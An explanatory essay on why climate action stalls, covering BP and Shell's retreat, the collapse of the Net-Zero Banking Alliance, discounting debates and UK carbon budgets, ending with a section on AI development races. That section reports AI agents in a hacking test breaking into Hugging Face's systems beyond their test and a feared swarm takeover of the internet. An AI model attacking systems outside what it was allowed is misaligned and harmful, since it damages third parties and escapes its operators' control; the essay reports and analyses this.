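Executives sometimes claim that the law requires them to maximise profit, but American legal scholars disagree about whether it does. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, argued that directors there must treat shareholders' welfare as their goal and may help others only as a means to it. Lynn Stout, a law professor at Cornell, called this duty a myth and pointed out that courts almost never punish directors for putting profit second.

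The disagreement matters less than it seems, because American courts generally defer to directors who can give a business reason for a decision. A steelmaker's board could justify cutting emissions by saying that it expects a carbon price and wants to be ready. Its legal position would be weaker if it said that it meant to lose $20 a tonne to benefit humanity.

British law requires directors to promote the success of the company for its shareholders, while having regard to the long term and the environment. In 2023 the environmental law charity ClientEarth tried to sue Shell's directors for mismanaging climate risk. The High Court refused to let the case proceed, mainly because weighing such risks is the directors' job. For the same reason, a court would also be reluctant to stop directors from cutting emissions. Shareholders are a stronger constraint, because they can replace directors who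 cost them money.

### How BP and Shell changed course

In August 2020 BP's chief executive, Bernard Looney, promised to cut oil and gas output by 40% from its 2019 level by 2030. That meant a drop from 2.6 million barrels of oil equivalent a day to 1.5 million, according to MEES, an energy newsletter. In 2023 BP reduced the planned cut to 25%. In 2025 it abandoned the cut and aimed to produce 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030. It also raised annual spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion and lowered planned spending on low-carbon businesses by more than $5 billion a year, to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion.

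Looney's successor, Murray Auchincloss, said BP's faith in a fast transition had been "misplaced" and that the company had gone "too far, too fast" (Webb and Anchondo, 2025, *BP embraces oil and gas, snubs renewables in corporate reset*). Demand for fuel had jumped after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and BP had less oil and gas to sell just as they became highly profitable again, according to Fortune. Its shares had also done worse than those of Shell and Exxon. The hedge fund Elliott had bought about 5% of the company and was pressing it to change, according to Reuters' *BP cuts renewable investment and boosts oil and gas in strategy shift* (2025).

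The low-carbon businesses have since cost BP more money. Norman (2026), in *BP braces for hit of up to $4.5bn*, reports that the company expected to write down its assets by $3 to $4.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly in these businesses, after forecasting write-downs of $4 to $5 billion at the end of 2025. Some of the write-downs reflect poor investments, and some probably reflect the decision to stop supporting them. In July 2026 a new chief executive was still promising to simplify the company and tighten spending (The Irish Times, *BP CEO says company must sharpen financial discipline*, 2026).

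Shell had never planned so large a cut. Its main target was to lower its net carbon intensity, the average emissions from each unit of energy it sells. A company can do this without emitting less. If it sells 100 units of oil and then adds 10 units of wind power, its intensity falls by 9% while it sells as much oil as before.

In March 2024 Shell weakened its 2030 target for cutting carbon intensity from 20% to 15–20% below 2016 levels, and dropped its 2035 target of a 45% cut. Shell explained that it had stopped supplying energy to homes in Europe and expected to sell less electricity than planned, and that the pace of the transition was too uncertain for a 2035 target. It also argued that the world needs new investment in oil and gas because output from existing fields declines by 4 to 5% a year, faster than it expects demand to fall. Carbon Brief's *Shell abandons 2035 emissions target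 and weakens 2030 goal* calls this a bet against the world meeting its climate goals, since the International Energy Agency found that a path to 1.5°C needs no new oil and gas investment.

At the same time, Shell announced that it wanted to cut emissions from customers' use of its oil products by 15 to 20% between 2021 and 2030. By the end of 2023, those emissions had fallen by 9%, from 569 to 517 million tonnes. The goal excludes natural gas, where Shell is expanding. In November 2025, Shell pulled out of two offshore wind projects (Vanguard's *Shell profits climb despite falling oil prices* (2026)). In October 2026, Shell (2026) announced that it had bought the Canadian producer ARC Resources and would enlarge a plant that liquefies gas for export.

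Both companies kept ambitious targets for cutting emissions from their own operations. BP aims to cut them by 45 to 50% from 2019 levels by 2030 and had achieved 38% by early 2025. Shell still plans to halve its operational emissions from 2016 levels. But its operations emitted 57 million tonnes in 2023, about a ninth of what its customers emitted by burning its oil products. Shell has also met part of the target by selling refineries and oil fields, which may keep emitting under new owners.

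The reverse happens too. If Shell sells less oil, other producers can sell more. In November 2024 a Dutch appeal court relied partly on this point when it overturned an order for Shell to cut its total emissions by 45%. Shell lists a carbon price among the policies it supports. Like the steelmaker, it can ask governments for a rule that binds everyone but decline to follow that rule until it exists.

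### Investors who own a piece of everything

A pension fund with shares in every large company owns BP, but it also owns insurers, food companies and ports that climate change will harm. It might therefore want BP to make emissions cuts that an investor who owns only BP shares would oppose. The British asset manager Legal & General takes roughly this view. It describes climate change as a "systemic long-term risk to our clients' portfolios", according to City AM's *BP suffers shareholder revolt over climate U-turn at crunch AGM*.

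The argument is limited because much of the damage from emissions doesn't fall on listed companies. Suppose a fund owns 1% of every listed company, and the steelmaker spends $80 to avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide. The fund bears 80 cents of the cost. By the estimate used earlier, the tonne would have done $190 of damage, so avoiding it saves the fund $1.90 if all the damage falls on listed companies, but only 19 cents if a tenth does. The fund gains overall only if listed companies bear more than 42% of the damage. They surely bear much less, since a lot of it consists of early deaths, lost harvests on small farms and repairs that governments pay for. Such a fund has reason to want more cuts than BP's other shareholders do, but far fewer than would be best for everyone.

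The evidence on what these investors do is mixed. José Azar and colleagues found in 2021 that the three largest index-fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, focused their talks with companies on big emitters, and that companies in which they held larger stakes later emitted less. That year all three helped a small hedge fund, Engine No. 1, put three new directors on Exxon's board. Their support then faded. BlackRock backed 47% of shareholder proposals on environmental and social matters in the year to mid-2021 and 4% three years later. It said many of the newer proposals were too prescriptive or made no economic sense. Republican politicians were also attacking it for "woke" investing throughout this period.

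At BP's annual meeting in April 2026, shareholders defended their right to climate information but did not make the company restore its old targets. They voted down the board's plan to reduce its climate reporting, and nearly a fifth of them opposed the chair. Wilson (2026), in *BP's AGM votes*, warns against treating this as a rejection of BP's strategy. She thinks many investors were objecting to the board's refusal, without a proper explanation, to put a climate group's resolution to the vote. Shell's investors gave 89% support to its climate strategy in 2021 and still gave 78% to the weaker version in 2024.

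### Pledges and who checks them

More than half of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies have promised to reach net zero, usually by 2050. Few of today's chief executives will be in office then, so nearer targets matter more. The Science Based Targets initiative, which environmental and business organisations set up in 2015, checks whether companies' targets are consistent with the Paris Agreement's temperature goals, and has approved those of thousands of companies. In March 2024 it removed the net-zero commitments of more than 200 companies, including Microsoft and Unilever, that had missed its deadline for submitting targets, but withdrawing its approval is the only penalty it can impose.

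Companies can also meet a target without cutting emissions by as much as they report. Anders Bjørn and colleagues studied 115 companies that had approved targets and reported cutting emissions from purchased energy by 31% between 2015 and 2019. Much of the reported cut came from certificates that let a buyer count its electricity as renewable without necessarily causing anyone to build a wind farm. Without the certificates, the cut was about 10%.

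Outsiders pay little attention to whether companies meet their emissions targets. Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu followed 1,041 companies with targets for 2020. About 60% reported meeting their target, 9% missed it, and 31% stopped mentioning it. Newspapers covered only three of the failures, and the researchers found no clear reaction from investors. A company that expects so little attention has little to lose by promising too much.

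### The rise and fall of the banking alliance

Pledges might work better if rivals made them together, since each could then cut emissions without falling behind the others. The UN Environment Programme's finance arm and 43 banks launched the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 based on this idea. Members promised to bring the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050 and to set targets for 2030. The alliance and groups of insurers and asset managers together formed the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, whose members managed $130 trillion in assets. The Japan Times (2024) describes them as vowing to put that sum into cutting emissions, but they had no plans to move most of it.

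The banking alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Its collapse took less than a year:

| | |
|---|---|
| December 2024 – January 2025 | The six largest US banks leave, and Canada's largest banks follow |
| April 2025 | Remaining members loosen the rules, so that banks no longer have to aim for 1.5°C |
| July – August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |
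| Late August 2025 | The alliance pauses its work and asks members to vote on ending membership |
| 3 October 2025 | Members vote to close it, with immediate effect |

The steering group presented the closure as a better way to support banks, and UNEP FI (2025) urged banks to keep their commitments. Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) notes that the alliance's guidance on setting targets remains available.

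Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) connects the departures with claims by some US lawmakers that membership broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict trade. In the steel example, if steelmakers agreed to halve emissions, the price of steel would rise by $80. If banks agreed not to lend to coal mines, a court might treat that as a boycott. A government can require steelmakers to halve emissions by law, but the companies might not be allowed to agree to it privately.

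Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of environmental agreements between competitors. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Rivals that are allowed to agree to do more for the environment could also use the opportunity to agree to do less. The EU and Britain have since published guidance on which environmental agreements they will permit, but American companies have no comparable assurance.

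No court ruled on whether the banking alliance was legal. Its members set their own targets and chose their own clients, which would have been a strong defence. But the legal risk was real. In October 2022, 19 Republican attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest US banks. Two years later, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shareholdings to reduce coal production. In August 2025, a federal judge let most of the case go ahead.

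Antitrust risk had already broken up the insurers' alliance. Munich Re left in March 2023, citing that risk, most of the other large members followed within months, and the group disbanded in April 2024. The asset managers' initiative suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock left (ESG Dive (2025)).

The timing of the banks' departures points more to politics. They stayed for two years after the attorneys general wrote to them, and started leaving a month after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Weak commitment explains why they left so easily, and why British and Swiss banks followed even after the rules had been loosened. As with the Paris Agreement, members faced no penalty for leaving, and staying had not required most banks to turn away much business.

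### Did the pledges change lending?

The best evidence comes from *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques Ibanez, 2024), which compares European banks that had joined the alliance with banks that had not. The members did not reduce lending to the industries they had targeted for cuts or finance more renewable energy projects. Their borrowers were also no more likely than other banks' borrowers to set climate targets or reduce their verified emissions. The estimates are precise enough to rule out even moderate effects.

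In an earlier version of the study, Sastry and colleagues found that making a commitment raised a bank's environmental, social and governance score, which many investors use. This helps to explain why banks still joined. They also found that members had cut lending to their priority industries, but no more than other banks had. Someone who looked only at the members would have credited the pledge with a change that was happening anyway. In MIT Sloan's account of the study, Verner said there has been "more talk than action".

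Research in poorer countries is more encouraging. *Walking the Talk* (2025) draws on interviews with 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit in 33 low- and middle-income countries. Banks that had signed international climate initiatives had greener management and lending practices than those that had not. Among 4,719 firms, those that borrowed from these banks were also more likely to make green investments.

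The two results are compatible. The banks that signed may already have cared about the environment, and a firm can buy efficient machinery while its total emissions grow. There may also be a real difference between the regions. A small manufacturer in a poor country often depends on one local bank, so that bank can influence it through advice and loan conditions, whereas a large European company can borrow elsewhere.

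Few large banks have accepted limits that would greatly reduce their business. TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025) reports that none of the banks it assessed had committed to end all finance for new oil and gas fields and new coal capacity, and that 61% had no policy to encourage high-emitting clients to change.

### Where voluntary action has helped

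Companies and environmental groups developed the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard method of counting a firm's emissions, long before most governments asked for them. The EU and California have since based reporting laws on it. Reporting seems to change behaviour when it is compulsory. In 2013, Britain began requiring listed companies to publish their emissions. Those companies then cut emissions at their plants by about 8% relative to similar European plants, according to Benedikt Downar and colleagues.

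Voluntary buyers can also pay for technologies that are still too expensive for everyone else, much as German households did for solar panels. In 2022 Stripe, Alphabet, Meta and others promised to spend $925 million on removing carbon dioxide from the air, which gave new carbon-removal companies customers before any government required removal. Long-term contracts with technology companies have also helped developers borrow money for wind and solar farms, though some of those farms would have been built anyway.

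Buyers like these can get the first plants built, but converting a whole industry costs far more. The world makes nearly 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year. If halving emissions cost $80 per tonne of steel everywhere, customers would pay about $150 billion more each year, and any of them could save money by buying from a steelmaker that hadn't cut its emissions.

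## How delayed damage weakens the case for paying now

Even a single world government, with no rivals to undercut it, would have a reason to put off climate policy, because it would pay for emissions cuts now and most of the benefit would come decades later. The delay is often blamed on short-sightedness, a label that covers several different problems. Economists disagree about how much a future loss ought to count, which is a separate question from how much voters and politicians actually care about it. Waiting also makes the job harder, because power stations and buildings last for decades and carbon dioxide accumulates in the meantime.

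### What a future loss is worth today

Economists compare costs at different dates with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they mark down future costs and benefits. At 3%, a loss of $103 next year counts as $100 today. The usual formula for choosing the rate goes back to the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The term δ (delta) is pure time preference, which is how much less a person's wellbeing counts for each year it is delayed, solely because it comes later. The term η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much. The product ηg therefore discounts future losses because they will fall on richer people.

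In 2006 Nicholas Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank, published a review for the British government that called for large, immediate emissions cuts. The table compares his values with a set close to those of William Nordhaus, his best-known critic.

| | δ | η | g | r | What $1 trillion of damage in 100 years counts as today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
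| Close to Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |

A government using Stern's values would pay up to $249 billion now to prevent that damage. A government using the other set of values would pay about a fiftieth as much, even if it agreed with Stern on all the science. Nordhaus (2006) argued in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* that Stern's recommendations depend decisively on a discount rate near zero.

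### The case for each rate

Stern saw no moral reason to care less about people because they are born later. He set δ at 0.1% a year only because humanity might not survive to suffer the damage. If δ is 1.5%, the wellbeing of someone alive in a century counts for 23% as much as that of someone alive today. Ramsey called it ethically indefensible to discount wellbeing just because it comes later.

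Nordhaus replied that economists should start from how people save and invest, rather than from their own ethics. If investments earn 5.5% a year, $4.7 billion invested today will grow to $1 trillion in a century, enough to pay for all the damage. Spending $249 billion to prevent that damage would leave our descendants poorer than investing the same money. But this works only if somebody sets up such a fund and nobody withdraws money from it for 100 years. The people who profit from economic growth may not be the ones who lose their farms, and safe investments such as government bonds have paid far less than 5.5%.

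He also gave an example, which the Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs Stern* quotes. Suppose a flaw in the climate system will cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. Stern's method would justify paying about $7 trillion today, or 15% of a year's world consumption, to remove it. The sum is so large because the losses grow with the economy at 1.3% a year and are discounted at only 1.4%, so the endless series of losses adds up to hundreds of times one year's loss. Nordhaus calls this absurd. It is certainly strange, but a 5.5% rate also gives strange results. At that rate, losing the whole of today's world economy in 500 years would count as a loss of only a few hundred dollars now.

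The ethical disagreement over δ has attracted the most attention, but it accounts for only about a third of the difference between the two rates. Using Stern's δ and leaving the other values unchanged raises the $4.7 billion to only $18 billion. The rest of the difference comes from g, which is how fast people grow richer, and η, which is how much that matters. A high η is an egalitarian choice, so anyone who uses it to argue that today's rich should pay less to help richer future people should also want them to give much more to today's poor. And if warming leaves some people poorer than their grandparents, g is negative for them and the formula gives their losses extra weight.

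Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's low discount rate but stressed that economists are much less sure of the right rate than they appear. This uncertainty favours earlier action. If 1.4% and 5.5% are equally likely to be right, the present value of the damage is the average of $249 billion and $4.7 billion, about $127 billion. That is equivalent to using a single rate of 2.1%, well below the 3.45% midpoint of the two rates.

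Specialists have since moved closer to Stern. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) reports that the median expert recommended a discount rate of 2%, and that more than three-quarters found this rate acceptable. At 2%, the $1 trillion counts as $138 billion. The more than 200 experts still disagreed widely, with recommendations ranging from 0 to 10% in an earlier version of the study. Their most common answer for pure time preference was zero and the average was 1.1%, according to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018). In 2021, Peter Howard and Derek Sylvan surveyed 738 economists who had published on climate change, and about three-quarters strongly agreed that immediate and drastic action was necessary.

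However, discounting explains little of the shortfall in policy. Nordhaus wanted a carbon price that starts low and rises. Even with a discount rate well above Stern's, he estimated in 2017 that a tonne of carbon dioxide causes $31 of damage. The average American carbon price in 2020 was 73 cents, about a fortieth of that.

### Voters pay for relief and ignore prevention

Politicians respond more to votes than to present values, and the best evidence on how voters treat prevention comes from natural disasters such as floods and storms. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied about 3,100 American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They tested whether the president's party did better in a county after the federal government spent more there on disaster relief, such as payments for lost crops, or on preparedness, such as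 flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time and removed the effect of nationwide swings.

If disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and too small to tell apart from zero.

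Yet preparedness was the better use of money. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage in the next four-year term and $15 in all. These figures are rough, because the margin of error on the $7 runs from under $2 to about $13, and new projects may prevent less damage per dollar than past ones did on average. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness, which is close to how a president who wanted only to be re-elected would have split the money.

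In the study, who received the money mattered more to voters than when it was spent, although the title suggests that voters cannot see past the next election. Relief spending in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years, and voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Payments to individuals won votes, while relief that benefited everyone, such as clearing debris, did not. Nearly all preparedness spending was collective, so the data cannot show whether voters would reward prevention if the money were paid to them directly. Germany did roughly that when it paid owners of rooftop solar panels, and the payments built a loyal constituency.

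People may also oppose paying now because they don't know how preparing would help. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research that traces opposition to a lack of information about the advantages of preparing, rather than to inexperience with disasters.

### Does extreme weather change votes?

Growing damage would gradually solve the political problem if living through a disaster made people vote for climate policy. There is some evidence that it does, but the effects are local and depend on party. Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger found in 2020 that Californians living within 5 kilometres of a recent wildfire were 5 to 6 percentage points more likely to support costly environmental measures on the ballot. The effect was close to zero beyond 15 kilometres and in strongly Republican areas. In Europe, Roman Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022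 that unusual heat and dry spells raised environmental concern and the Green vote, mostly in regions with a cool or temperate climate.

Public attention to a disaster also fades. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Californians approved a $4.1 billion bond for their own flood defences with 64% of the vote. Experts had already been warning about the levees before Katrina. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. Healy and Malhotra note that by mid-2008 only 2% of voters there called flood protection their top concern. The questions differed, which exaggerates the fall, but the fall is too large for the wording to explain all of it.

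### Governments that impose early costs

Governments sometimes make voters pay now for a distant benefit. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs studied pension policy in Britain, Germany, Canada and the United States. Canada, for example, raised contributions to its public pension plan from 5.6% of covered earnings in 1996 to 9.9% in 2003 so that the plan could pay future retirees. Jacobs concluded that governments make such investments when they feel safe from electoral punishment, expect the investment to deliver the promised benefits, and can overcome opposition from the groups that would bear the cost. Promising voters a benefit is harder with climate policy than with pensions, because Canadian workers' contributions paid for Canadian pensions, whereas most of the benefit of a country's emissions cuts goes abroad.

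Jared Finnegan's *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking* applies similar reasoning to climate policy in rich democracies. He found that countries with proportional voting do more, and put more of the cost on consumers relative to industry. A party that loses 3% of the vote under proportional rules loses about 3% of the seats, while under British or American rules it can lose power. Countries where government and industry bargain regularly also do more, because the two can agree on how to compensate those who lose.

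Countries with proportional voting tend to be alike in other ways, so this comparison cannot establish the cause. The oil crises of the 1970s offer a better test because they hit many countries at once. *Institutions and Climate Change* (Campos, Ginefra and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that countries with proportional voting and strong welfare states kept their high fuel taxes afterwards, while countries with winner-takes-all voting let theirs fall by 20 to 40% in real terms over the next decade. Proportional voting and strong welfare states did not protect the taxes where trade unions opposed them, which fits the earlier evidence about coal and steel unions.

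### Power stations that outlast governments

Many of the buildings and machines that use fossil fuels will still be in use long after the ministers who approved them have left office. A gas boiler lasts about 15 years, a coal power station 40 or more, and a badly insulated house can last a century. The money spent on building a power station is gone whether it runs or not, so the comparison is between the cost of keeping it running and the full cost of building and running a clean replacement.

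Suppose coal power costs $70 a megawatt-hour, made up of $35 to pay for the plant and $35 for fuel and staff, and clean power costs $80. A company chooses the cheaper option and builds a coal plant. Ten years later clean power has fallen to $60, and nobody would build a new coal plant. But the existing one stays open because its owner needs only $35 a megawatt-hour to cover fuel and staff. If the plant emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a lasting carbon price of about $11 a tonne would have been enough to stop the company building it. Closing it now takes a price of about $28, even though clean power has become a quarter cheaper. By then the plant also has employees and owners who will fight to keep it.

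In 2019, Dan Tong and colleagues estimated that the world's existing power stations, factories, vehicles and buildings would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if people used them for their normal lifetimes. By the rule of thumb in the first section, that means another 0.3°C of warming. Power stations that companies were planning or building at the time would add 188 billion tonnes. These estimates assume that no one intervenes. Governments can retire plants early or fit some of them with carbon capture, but somebody has to bear the loss.

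### Why a late start needs steeper cuts

Suppose the world limits its future carbon dioxide emissions to 800 billion tonnes, enough for about 0.36°C of further warming. Emissions start at today's 40 billion tonnes a year and must fall in a straight line to zero.

| When cuts begin | Tonnes left by then | Years to reach zero | Cut needed every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 800 billion | 40 | 1 billion tonnes |
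| In 10 years | 400 billion | 20 | 2 billion tonnes |
| In 15 years | 200 billion | 10 | 4 billion tonnes |

After 20 years at today's level, the whole 800 billion is gone.

A late start is even more expensive because equipment lasts for decades. Suppose all emissions came from plants that last 40 years, with their ages evenly spread, so that one-fortieth of them wore out each year. If the world started now, it could replace each plant with a clean one when it wore out. If it kept replacing old plants with dirty ones for another ten years, it would then have to cut emissions twice as fast as plants wear out to keep total emissions the same, and half the plants would close early.

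One reasonable argument for waiting is that clean technology keeps getting cheaper and a richer world can afford it more easily. The falling price of solar power supports the first point, but solar panels became cheap largely because governments paid for them when they were expensive. If everyone had waited, the price would have fallen much less. The argument better justifies delaying the closure of young fossil-fuel plants than continuing to build new ones.

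### Promises a successor can break

Because cutting emissions takes decades, a policy has to survive many elections, and a parliament can usually repeal what an earlier one passed. A government also has reason to break its own promises, since it may announce a high future carbon price to persuade companies to build clean plants, then give in to voters who want cheaper fuel. Companies foresee this problem, which economists call time inconsistency, and invest less. Campos and colleagues cite an estimate that American electricity utilities would own 59% more plant and equipment in the long run if regulators could credibly promise not to cut their returns after they had built it. The estimate covers utilities in general, but wind and solar farms also need most of their money at the start.

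Thomas Hale points out in *Long Problems* (2024) that supporters of a long-term policy have to defend it repeatedly, while its opponents need to win only once. Milan quotes the book in *Hale on why climate stability advocates are often confounded*.

Courts can sometimes make climate policy harder to reverse. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the emissions reduction until after 2030, threatening the freedom of younger people, who would then face drastic restrictions. Within months the government moved its climate neutrality target from 2050 to 2045. But in 2024 the next government loosened the yearly limits for individual sectors such as transport, which had been missing its targets.

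Some economists have proposed an independent climate authority modelled on central banks. Campos and colleagues think the comparison is imperfect, because a central bank aims at one number and soon learns whether it has succeeded, while a climate authority would have to steer many industries for decades. An unelected body that could raise petrol prices would also be an obvious target for parties seeking votes.

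### Britain's carbon budgets

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 is the best-known attempt to deal with the problem by law. It sets an emissions target for 2050, originally an 80% cut from 1990 levels and since 2019 net zero. Governments must also set five-year caps, called carbon budgets, almost 12 years before each one begins. An independent Climate Change Committee advises on the caps and reports on progress every year.

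On 24 June 2026, the House of Commons approved the seventh carbon budget by 238 votes to 94 (CIBSE Journal, *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042*). It limits emissions to 535 million tonnes from 2038 to 2042, 87% below 1990 levels. The Conservatives and Reform UK, a right-wing party, opposed it (Holder, *'A decisive moment'*).

So far Britain has met its carbon budgets, though coal's decline and the 2008 recession made the early ones easier. It is also on track for the fourth and fifth, according to Zemo Partnership's *Climate Change Committee urges faster electrification in latest progress report* (2026). The outlook for later targets is worse. The government has no plan for 17% of the cuts needed for Britain's 2030 pledge, Carbon Brief reports. Summaries of the Climate Change Committee's 2026 report disagree about what share of the cuts have sound plans behind them. The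 Institution of Civil Engineers' *Takeaways from 2026 CCC progress report* gives 58%, while *A Breakdown of the 2026 Climate Change Committee's Emissions Report*, from the campaign group Zero Hour, gives 44%. For the sixth budget (2033 to 2037), ministers are relying on a rapid expansion of carbon removal after 2030, but the committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) finds that they have given little detail on how to achieve it.

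This is what one would expect if governments find it easier to set a cap for their successors than to raise costs for their own voters. The Act sets no fine for a government that misses a budget, but it does let campaigners go to court. In 2022 and 2024 the High Court ruled that the government's plans were too vague or optimistic to be lawful, which forced ministers to rewrite them. Courts can require a better plan, but they have no power to carry out the measures in it, such as installing heat pumps.

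A simple majority in Parliament could repeal the Act, as the Conservatives have promised to do. Even without repeal, priorities can change quickly. By October 2026 Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and VoteClimate's *Budget 2026* (2026) called his government's first Budget a sign of indifference to the climate crisis. But the seventh carbon budget remains law, and the Act's main achievement is that his ministers must either produce a plan for meeting it or publicly ask Parliament to change it.

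Contracts may bind governments more tightly than targets do. Britain guarantees wind and solar farms a fixed price for their electricity for 15 or 20 years, and a government that refused to pay would face claims for compensation and frighten investors in other industries. But this protection is incomplete. In July 2025 Reform UK's deputy leader, Richard Tice, warned developers that his party would try to strike down contracts awarded in the next auction.

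### Damage and savings that come early

Much of the damage from climate change is already here, so it may seem odd to call it delayed. Katie White, the minister who presented the seventh carbon budget, told MPs who thought of climate change as a problem for tomorrow to step outside. The Met Office had just confirmed that day as the hottest June day on record (Westminster Brief's *Climate change* (2026)).

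Heatwaves like that one make the danger harder to ignore, but they result from past emissions. The IPCC found that even if the world cut emissions sharply, the effect on temperature would take around 20 years to stand out from natural variation. Shade, flood defences and cooler hospitals help within one term of office, so present damage strengthens the case for adaptation more than the case for mitigation, whose climate benefits still come later. Clean air is an important exception. Closing a coal plant immediately reduces the soot that people nearby breathe, so a government that cared only about its own citizens' health this decade would still want to close many coal plants.

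Clean technology can also start saving households money quickly, but they have to pay for the equipment first. The British government claims that an electric car can cost up to £1,400 a year less to run and that solar panels can save a family up to £500 a year (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy security, jobs and investment boost through climate action*). Those are best cases, and even a family that saves the full £500 a year needs 12 years to recover £6,000 spent on panels. Tenants cannot install them at all. For the country as a whole, the net cost of reaching net zero is small, at about 0.2% of national income a year according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026). But MPs on the Environmental Audit Committee warned that public consent cannot be assumed when costs come early and fall unevenly (Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive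 Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government*).

The delay in climate damage is therefore a poor explanation for building new coal plants where wind and solar are cheaper. A better one is that coal's owners and workers oppose the switch. The delay matters much more for low-carbon steel, low-carbon aviation fuel and carbon removal, which give buyers no savings to offset the cost.

High interest rates also make solar power more expensive, because nearly all the cost of a solar farm comes at the start. If a farm costs $1,000 per kilowatt and lasts 25 years, a developer who borrows at 4% repays $64 a year for each kilowatt. At 10%, a common rate in poorer countries, the repayment is $110 a year. High rates add much less to the cost of gas power, because a gas plant costs less to build and its operator buys most of the fuel as the plant runs.

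## How the same obstacles appear in AI development

The companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their leaders have warned for years that such models could do great harm, but have kept training stronger ones. They mostly warn that people could misuse a model, for instance to attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. They also warn that a model could act against the intentions of the people who run it and be too capable for them to stop.

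The second risk became easier to picture in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) could hack. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents joined the attack. The attack did minimal economic damage, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

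Some experts think the danger is much smaller. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which gives people time to adapt and keep control. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that today's language models can lead to human-level intelligence. President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that the technology is "almost completely good", with some bad elements to manage, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

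### A race in which caution costs time

A frontier AI developer that tests its models for longer than its rivals loses time, and perhaps customers and investors, much as a steelmaker that cuts emissions alone loses money on every tonne it sells. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this race between developers in *Racing to the Precipice*.

Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

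One example has two teams, with µ = 2 and e = 1. In the first case, neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point, but it also adds a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams stay completely safe.

If each team knows its own capability, a weak team can see it will probably lose unless it takes risks. In equilibrium, a team with capability x sets its safety at x/2, so a team with capability 0.5 sets its safety at 0.25 and accepts a 75% chance of disaster if it wins.

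If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader chooses its safety level based on the size of its lead. Suppose it is ahead by 0.3. If it set its safety level above 0.3, the other team could overtake it by dropping its own precautions, and would do so because it gets nothing from losing. The leader therefore chooses 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

The table gives the overall chance of disaster from the paper's formulas, with µ = 2 throughout.

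| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

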